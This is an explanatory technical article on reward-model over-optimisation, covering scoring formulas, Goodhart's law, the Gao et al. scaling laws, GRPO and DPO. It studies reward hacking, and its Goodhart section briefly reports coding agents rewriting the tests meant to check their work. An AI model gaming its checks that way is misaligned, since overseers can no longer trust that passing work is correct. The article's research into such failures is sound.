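# Reward-model over-optimisation and scoring against noisy reference texts

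## Proxy scores, reward models and reference texts

Reward-model over-optimisation is a failure in the training and use of language models in which an automatic score keeps rising while the quality of the output gets worse. It can happen when developers improve a model by raising such a score, as they often do, and push it too far, because the score only approximates quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The name comes from the reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. The same problem can arise with any other imperfect score, including one that compares the output with a reference text such as a human translation, a model answer or a source document.

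The proxy score is the number that training raises. True quality is what the designers want, and they can only sample it, through human ratings or a test they trust. The policy is the language model that they train or sample from, and the starting policy is the same model before any optimisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a working test that identifies over-optimisation when the proxy score rises from one step to the next while independently measured quality falls. An exploit that raises the score but leaves quality flat is not over-optimisation by this test, though it still counts as "reward hacking", the wider term.

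Training needs many verdicts on quality, and human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers optimise proxies instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the usual proxies (models of human preference, AI judges, and programs that check answers) and describe all of them as lossy compression. Each reduces the many things people care about to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score.

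### From comparisons to a reward model

To build a reward model, developers show raters a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. The model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests that statisticians also use to rank sports teams, links these numbers to the raters' choices:

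P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The formula then puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and in the second case the correction to the gap between the scores is almost three times as strong. Repeating these corrections over the whole set of comparisons produces a scoring function. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers commonly make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

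The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero, and comparing them with another reward model's raw scores is of little use. The formula also has no term for careless raters, so a mistaken choice affects the scores exactly as a considered one does.

### Two ways to raise the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. A larger n optimises the score more strongly, because a search through a thousand responses will find rarer ones than a search through four, including some that the reward model overrates.

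Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. The policy produces a response, or rollout, and the scorer rates it. The training program then works out which small change to the policy's parameters would make that rollout more likely, and applies the change in proportion to how good the rollout was:

change in parameters ∝ (how good) × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and ∇ marks the direction in which that probability grows fastest. A negative value for "how good" makes the response less likely. The raw score works poorly as this factor because its zero is arbitrary and it varies a lot from sample to sample. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, and call the remainder the advantage. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the response makes updates less noisy without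 changing their average.

Where does the baseline come from? In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard method, a second network of about the policy's own size learns to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without that network. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

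advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Every token of the rollout gets this same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's "clipping", which limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability.

For the question "How many legs does a spider have?", a group of four rollouts might include three with the answer eight and one with the answer six. (Groups can be larger; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.) A scorer that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one produces the scores 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so each "eight" gets an advantage of +0.58 and the "six" gets −1.73. If all four rollouts had the same score, the formula as written would divide zero by zero. Practical versions, such as the one in *OR Else* (2026), avoid this by adding a small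 constant to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, and the prompt adds nothing to the update.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can turn small, noisy differences in score within a group into large differences in advantage. Ignoring the small constant, scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 yield exactly the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all the rollouts are correct and the scorer reacts slightly to their wording, the update is based only on wording.

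### Measuring drift from the starting policy

Both methods move the policy's output away from that of the starting policy, and researchers need a number for how far. They generally use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old distribution Q over possible responses y, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the starting policy answers the spider question with "eight" 60% of the time and "six" 40% of the time, and training shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.31, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people in the field often call it one.

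KL divergence is appealing partly because it is easy to estimate. Without listing every possible response, one can sample some from the trained policy and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained and starting policies give them. For best-of-n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n requires no sampling and gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues use it as the exact value, while Wahi, citing later work by Beirami and colleagues, gives it as an upper bound. The true divergence can be lower than the formula's value when the starting policy repeats itself. If that policy always produces the same response, best-of-n changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

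The better reason for measuring drift has to do with where a scorer is reliable. A reward model has learned from a certain range of text. Strong optimisation, as Wang and colleagues put it, drives the policy into regions that were thinly represented there, and superficial features can then dominate the score. KL divergence grows sharply when the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy almost never gave, so it serves as a rough warning of that move. Many training set-ups go further and subtract a multiple of it from the score, as a penalty for straying. (Papers often call the frozen copy used for this comparison the "reference model", which has nothing to do with reference texts.)

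KL divergence is only a rough warning of over-optimisation. A policy can pick up harmless habits of phrasing that raise the divergence without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats. For that reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across different methods. Wahi adds that a serious scoring error may be very close to the starting policy, where no limit on drift would keep the policy from reaching it.

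### What a scorer takes from a reference text

Reference-based scoring compares a model's output with a reference text, either instead of using a reward model or alongside one. The methods differ mainly in how much of the reference they use, and therefore in which of its faults they pass on.

Word overlap is the oldest approach. ROUGE, from summarisation, chiefly measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the output. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how much of the output's wording appears in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. Both can count sequences of words as well as single words. The simplest ROUGE-style score is the share of the reference's words that the response contains. The table applies it to the spider question with a right, a wrong and an oddly worded reference.

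| Response | Reference: "A spider has eight legs" | Reference: "A spider has six legs" | Reference: "Four pairs, like any arachnid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A spider has eight legs" (true) | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| "A spider has six legs" (false) | 4/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| "Three pairs, like any insect" (false) | 0/5 | 0/5 | 3/5 |

Even with a perfect reference, the response with the false "six" fails to match only one word in five. With the oddly worded but correct reference, a false response in the same style scores higher than a true one in plain English. Word overlap measures how closely a response matches the reference's wording, so facts affect the score only through the words they change.

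Learned metrics are designed to recognise similar meaning in different words. Researchers train a network on human ratings, typically of translations, and the network takes an output and its reference as input and predicts the rating a person would give. It can therefore score "eight legs" and "four pairs of legs" as nearly equivalent. But because it compares something like overall meaning, it can also give a high score to an output that differs from the reference only in a single number.

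A judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade or compare outputs. They can include a reference in the prompt and ask whether the response agrees with it. How the judge uses the reference depends on the instructions, but it can also draw on what it learned in training. If the reference contains the error that spiders have six legs, a judge that has learned they have eight could base its verdict on either number.

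An answer check uses far less of the reference text, only its final answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the output is equivalent to the stored answer and 0 otherwise, then uses that reward in the GRPO formula. The program or model that decides whether the answers match is called a verifier. The reference's style has almost no effect on the reward, though a crude verifier that only compares strings would still reject "eight" if the stored answer were "four pairs". The check also ignores the rest of the response, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets a reward of 1. But a mistake in the stored answer directly changes the reward. If the stored answer to the spider question is "six", the four rollouts above score 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each "eight" then has an advantage of −0.58, while the single wrong rollout has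 an advantage of +1.73, the largest in magnitude in the group.

Rubrics lie in between. A person or, often now, a language model turns the reference into a list of criteria, such as "gives the number of legs as eight" and "mentions that spiders are arachnids". A judge then checks each response against the list. The rubric discards most of the reference's wording but keeps its claims, including any errors, and its choice of what to mention. Under these two criteria, the response "Eight" gets half marks even though it answers the question completely.

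### Goodhart's law

The principle behind over-optimisation is older than language models. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens.

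In the *regressional* case, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then a response that scores two points above the mean is expected to be only one point above the mean in true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Both are correct, because the discount corrects the estimate of the chosen candidate's quality but does not recover a better candidate who was passed over because of noise.

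Extremal effects arise when a measure loses its usual relation to the goal at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge can work well in ordinary weather but read too low in a gale beyond its design limits. For reward models, Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Under the simple normal model, regressional error can shrink the gains in true quality but cannot reverse them, so a fall in true quality needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to be the main one.

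In the *causal* case, the measure and the goal are correlated, but acting on the measure does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher who raises the marks in the register does not make the pupils any better. Similarly, informative answers tend to be long, but a policy that pads its answers does not make them more informative.

In the adversarial case, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the perhaps legendary story of colonial India, where the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to exploit a measure in this way. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists adversarial exploitation as a known problem, citing coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

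### Accuracy and style, fixed and fresh

The three spider references show two faults that are easy to confuse. Accuracy noise is false, missing or unsupported content, as in "A spider has six legs". "Four pairs, like any arachnid" is accurate but has style noise, meaning that its wording, length or format changes a response's score regardless of whether the response is correct. A better scorer, such as the answer check, can remove much of the style noise without changing the reference. Accuracy noise is harder to remove because correcting "six" requires getting the right answer from a person or another source.

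Errors also differ in whether they repeat. The wrong key is a fixed error, so each time the spider question appears in training, the update pushes the policy towards "six" again, and longer training does not correct this. If the key is right but the verifier misreads one response in ten at random, a right response scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Over many rollouts these mistakes largely cancel, and the policy still moves towards "eight", though less steadily. They cancel only if the misreadings are unrelated to the content of the responses. If the verifier mostly misreads long responses, for example, the policy learns to write short ones.

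Some fixed errors are harmless. Wahi points out that a scorer which adds the same constant to every response still ranks them all correctly, and GRPO removes the constant anyway when it subtracts the group average. An error matters only if it changes the order of the responses that the policy produces.

Random scoring errors affect best-of-n selection more than they affect training. Best-of-n scores each response once and keeps the highest-scoring one, so errors do not average out, and a response scored too high by chance can be selected. A reward model can turn random errors into fixed ones. Raters make random mistakes when they compare responses, and with enough comparisons most of these offset each other when the model is fitted. The rest remain in the model's parameters, so a given response to a given prompt gets the same wrong score every time.

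## Optimising a reward model against a known gold standard

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of responses at every stage of optimisation. Human raters could judge it, but detecting small differences in quality takes a great many ratings, and fitting a curve takes many such measurements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the raters with a large reward model, the gold reward model. They defined a response's true quality as the score this model gives it, which a computer can calculate for as many responses as the experiment needs.

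The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Gao and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy and marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against these proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

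These labels contain no random errors because they always favour the response with the higher gold score. Any errors the proxies made therefore came from their size, limited data and training.

One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and out of 30,000, it was one about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The pothole answer got a higher gold score than the sponge, but few people would prefer it, which points to a weakness in the design. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch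 between the labels and what people want.

### The two fitted laws

The laws give the average gold score R as a function of drift from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues measure drift by d, the square root of the KL divergence, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change. For best-of-n they found

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning with PPO

R = d(α − β log d)

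The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/2β, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1.

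| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score back to zero at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| Invented example | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Peak in the example | 1.25 at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) | 1.79 at d = 4.48 (20 nats) |
| Back to zero in the example | d = 5 (25 nats) | d = 12.2 (148 nats) |

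In the best-of-n example, 6.25 nats corresponds to n of about 1,400. Raising n to 60,000 would lower the gold score only from 1.25 to 1.16, and erasing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n requires an impractical amount of sampling long before over-optimisation does severe damage. PPO is not limited in this way, since its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in these experiments.

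Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a ceiling that helps to explain why quality rises in proportion to d. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no way of choosing among them can raise the average by more than σ√(2 × KL), which is about 1.41 × σ × d. They show that the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, then choose the t that minimises this bound. If gold scores are normally distributed and scaled to σ = 1, α cannot exceed about 1.41, even with a perfect scorer.

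Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula fitted the new results well. This is good evidence for the formula, because a curve with two free coefficients can easily fit data that its inventors have already seen. The reinforcement learning formula passed a weaker test. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen whole runs when they chose the formula.

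That law also fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the resulting law extrapolates much worse. The proxy score was harder to model than the gold score. It rises roughly linearly with d, but not closely enough for a linear fit to predict it.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models over-optimise less. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small drop in β changes the peak a lot. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises it from 1.79 to 2.24.

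More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their mix of size and data, and found weak evidence for this. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a law for how much drift a given amount of preference data can support.

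Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, which is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. On this evidence, the safe amount of optimisation depends mainly on the proxy. But the comparison covers only two policy sizes, both from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues thought the laws might break down for models able to exploit a proxy deliberately.

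Best-of-n and PPO look very different when plotted against KL divergence, because PPO has a much higher KL divergence for the same improvement. They look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although PPO at first needs a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score and then reaches a higher peak gold score.

### Penalties and fresh reward models

Gao and colleagues left the usual KL penalty out of their main runs and tested it separately, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller drift from its starting point. But at any given drift, the penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score, so its effect was like stopping the unpenalised run early. It did raise the *proxy* score at a given drift, which widened the gap between the two scores.

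If this holds generally, a KL penalty is a convenient way to choose when to stop training but will not raise the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

Another defence is to collect new comparisons from the current policy now and then, and train a new reward model on them. The fitted law allows a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, and that α and β stay the same. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages together give

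R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single stage is βd log k. This gain cannot keep growing with k, since quality would then be unlimited, and Gao and colleagues expected the law to fail for very short stages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same kind of gold-model design to study a different remedy, combining several proxies.

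### Why ordinary noise cannot cause the fall

In the regressional case of Goodhart's law, the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are both normal with mean zero and variances V and W respectively, the expected quality given a proxy score c is cV/(V + W).

A quality of x requires noise of c − x. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−x²/2V) × exp(−(c − x)²/2W)

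Seen as a function of x, this is again a normal curve, so its mean is at its highest point. Setting the slope of the exponent to zero gives x/V = (c − x)/W, and solving for x gives

E[X | proxy = c] = c × V/(V + W)

If the means are not zero, one subtracts both from c before applying the formula, then adds the mean of X to the result. Gao and colleagues prove that the same formula holds approximately for noise with any distribution, as long as the noise stays within narrow bounds.

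With V = 1, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4 if W = 0.25 and 0.6 if W = 4. The table shows the effect on best-of-n.

| | Proxy gain, n = 16 | True gain, n = 16 | Proxy gain, n = 1,000 | True gain, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 (noise as large as quality) | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| W = 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

More noise makes the true gain a smaller share of the apparent gain, but in each row the true gain still grows with n. The fraction V/(V + W) is positive at any noise level, so a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality.

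The gold scores in the experiment fell, so something in this model must be wrong for real reward models. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and α is smaller than the slope of that line. Gao and colleagues attribute this gap to noise, and most of the β term, which produces the fall, to extremal effects. Their interpretation fits the finding that β shrinks as reward models get larger, if larger models score unfamiliar responses more accurately. However, it is based on fitted curves, and the experiments did not test it directly.

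### Noise that can cause a fall

Noise alone can make quality decline if it is not normal or not independent of quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens to best-of-n as n grows without limit, assuming that true quality has a maximum. With independent normal noise, average quality approaches that maximum. With Laplace noise, whose large errors become rarer at a constant exponential rate, average quality levels off above the starting average. With heavy-tailed noise, such as Student's t distribution, it rises at first, then falls back to the starting average.

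Normal and heavy-tailed noise differ in the most likely explanation for an extremely high score. Under normal noise, an error of 10 standard deviations is far less likely than an error of 9, so a very high score probably comes from a good response plus a slightly smaller error. Under heavy-tailed noise, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score provides almost no information about quality, and selecting the top response is effectively picking one at random.

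Heavy-tailed errors alone therefore bring quality back to its starting level but no lower. Quality can fall further if the scorer's errors vary most on bad responses, because the highest scores eventually go to bad responses with large positive errors. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can then do worse than random selection, even when the noise at each level of quality is normally distributed. In one of their simulations where quality declined, the scorer's rank accuracy was still 0.828, so fairly high accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not rule out the problem.

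For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for where the trouble starts. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal, that right answers score higher on average by m, and that the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is larger by s. The highest of n normal scores is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above its mean. The best wrong answer therefore catches up with the best right answer when s × √(2 log n) = m, or

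n = exp(m²/2s²)

With m = 1, this happens at about 7 samples when s = 0.5 and about 3,000 when s = 0.25. The formula only roughly approximates the best n, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to a property that average accuracy hardly reflects. A developer could see steady improvement up to n = 100 without knowing which side of the turning point the scorer is on.

### The curve need not be a hump

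Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the rise and fall of true quality an "inevitable property" of best-of-n and similar methods. Under their own mathematics, however, true quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

The shape depends on how true quality varies with proxy rank. Imagine sorting all the responses that the starting policy might give to a prompt by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. Best-of-n returns a response of rank u with density n × u^(n−1), so its average quality is

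V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

As n grows, the weight moves towards the top ranks. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies in the top 1%. If Q rises throughout, more sampling always helps, however inaccurate the numerical values of the scores are. If Q rises and then falls near the top, V also rises and then falls once n is large enough to put enough weight on those ranks. Khalaf and colleagues therefore identify the four shapes by whether Q is rising or falling at each end.

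They also state that V can turn at most once, which is too strong. Suppose that responses are good in the top 0.1% by proxy score, bad from there down to the 90th percentile, good from the 90th down to the 50th, and bad below that. Best-of-n then returns a good response 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that, in general, V has no more turns than Q. Stopping at the first sign of decline is therefore optimal for a developer if Q has a single peak, but may not be otherwise.

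The same reasoning limits what a test at small n can show. Best-of-n is barely affected by ranks much above 1 − 1/n. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of responses will hardly show up at n = 50, and fitting a curve to results up to that n cannot rule it out.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some training methods do without the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from a mathematical fact about the KL penalty. If training maximises a reward r minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, the best possible policy π gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/λ). Turning this around gives

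r = λ × log(π/π₀) + a constant

where the constant is the same for all responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the constant drops out. One can therefore put λ × log(π/π₀) in place of the reward and fit the policy to the raters' choices directly, without sampling any new responses.

Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO remove the step usually blamed for over-optimisation, in which the policy searches for unfamiliar responses that a fixed scorer overrates. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found over-optimisation. They trained open research models from the Pythia family, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts using 92,000 comparisons. They tried DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, with seven values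 of λ for each. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person. As the permitted drift grew, this win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, models often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data confirm the hump and the usefulness of d, but they don't show which of the two laws is better.

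Model size had a clear effect here, unlike in the earlier experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly over-optimised. The two findings are compatible because the policy in DPO is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and larger reward models had already proved more robust.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the trained policy. Take a prompt with three possible responses, where raters have compared only A and B and have split evenly between them. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the trained policy gives A and B 50% each or gives them 1% each and the unrated response C 98%. Real prompts have an enormous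 number of unrated responses. In a small simulated task, the three methods did shift a substantial share of probability onto sequences absent from the data.

The usual training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the fitted policy's accuracy in predicting raters' choices was almost unrelated to its win rate. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so the models were not just learning to write longer summaries.

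### Repetitions on newer models

The gold-model experiments of 2022 used GPT-3 models, and Rafailov and colleagues tested a second family, Gemma 2, in 2024. Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n design on a larger scale in 2026, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. They focused on how the best achievable gold score grows with the amount of preference data, and found that the growth is smooth and predictable. They left policy training and human preferences to later work, so their results do not cover PPO or how well a gold model represents people.

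Under reinforcement learning, the gold score still rises and then falls. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions against lists of grading criteria. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and was below its peak at step 600. On science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak. These runs show that the pattern extends beyond learned reward models, but they do not test the fitted formulas.

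Newer evidence on best-of-n is more reassuring. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 responses per prompt and a reliable check of correctness. Correctness rarely declined as n increased, and only in code generation. They also generated 256 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics questions and scored them with four reward models. None showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When they removed the question, one reward model's best n fell from 64 to 4, and correctness at n = 256 was 6 percentage points below the peak. The statistically clear decline disappeared when they masked the question's text but kept the usual layout, which suggests that the unfamiliar format did more damage than the missing information.

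Much of the 2022 study still lacks a comparable test on recent models. That includes the findings that policy size hardly matters and that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. Gao and colleagues considered the second finding fragile.

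## Noisy preference labels and how much optimisation they support

The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments contained no random errors, but human raters are less consistent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* says they usually agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. A reward model learns some of their mistakes, and the policy can then exploit those mistakes. More comparisons support more optimisation, but Aouad and colleagues show that the amount grows very slowly.

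### How far M comparisons can go

Aouad and colleagues treat preference training as a problem of choosing from a very large list of possible responses. The quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible as an answer with probability p. Raters compare M pairs of responses, which are picked without knowledge of the responses' quality or of which prompt will come up. The policy receives the comparison results and the admissible responses, and chooses one of those responses.

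The policy's gain is the average quality of its choice minus μ. The starting policy knows nothing about quality, so its gain is zero. If the trained policy may drift from it by at most K nats of KL divergence, its gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit therefore depends on whichever is smaller, the permitted drift or the logarithm of the amount of relevant data.

The drift half, σ√(2K), is the ceiling from the previous section, and it follows from a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t × (quality − μ) for some positive t. Under the starting policy, quality is normal and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2), so

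t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the lowest bound then produces σ√(2K).

For the data half, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM are admissible on average. A response that no rater has compared has expected quality μ, whatever information the policy has about the others. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, where Z is the larger of zero and the highest value of quality − μ among the compared, admissible responses. e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (quality − μ)) over those responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives the same inequality as before with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and choosing t in the same way completes the proof.

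The table assumes that every response is admissible (p = 1) and that K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | Drift beyond which the ceiling stops rising | Responses in a round robin | Average gain from choosing the best of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.26σ | 5.3 nats | 14 | 1.70σ |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 nats | 141 | 2.63σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 14.5 nats | 1,414 | 3.34σ |

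The first hundredfold increase in data raises the ceiling by 1.19σ, and the next by only 0.94σ. Each increase also allows about 4.6 more nats of drift, so a developer using best-of-n with a hundred times as many comparisons can use about a hundred times as many samples. Irrelevant comparisons add little. If only one response in a hundred is admissible for a given prompt, 10,000 comparisons give the same ceiling as 100 do in the table.

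The last two columns show what a simple design achieves. Aouad and colleagues take √(2M) responses, rounded down, and compare every pair once. Without label noise, this produces a complete ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked admissible response. The ceiling is 1.6 to 1.9 times the gain from this design at the sizes in the table, and only √2 times for very large M and fixed p. A knockout tournament would do better, finding the best of 10,001 responses with 10,000 comparisons, for an average gain of 3.85σ. But it chooses later pairs based on earlier results, which the model does not allow.

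### What wrong labels change

Aouad and colleagues model noisy raters with the Bradley–Terry formula, dividing the difference in quality by a noise scale β. The labels range from almost always favouring the better response when β is small to being close to a coin toss when β is very large. This noise doesn't change the ceiling, because the proof uses the number of responses that raters compared and not the accuracy of their labels.

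Noise lowers the gain a policy can achieve. In the round robin, the policy now ranks each response by its win rate. The errors in the comparisons are independent and largely cancel, so with enough responses the policy's choice is almost as good as the best one. The achievable gain grows in proportion to √min{K, log(p√(2M))}, as it does without noise, but the constant now depends on β/σ.

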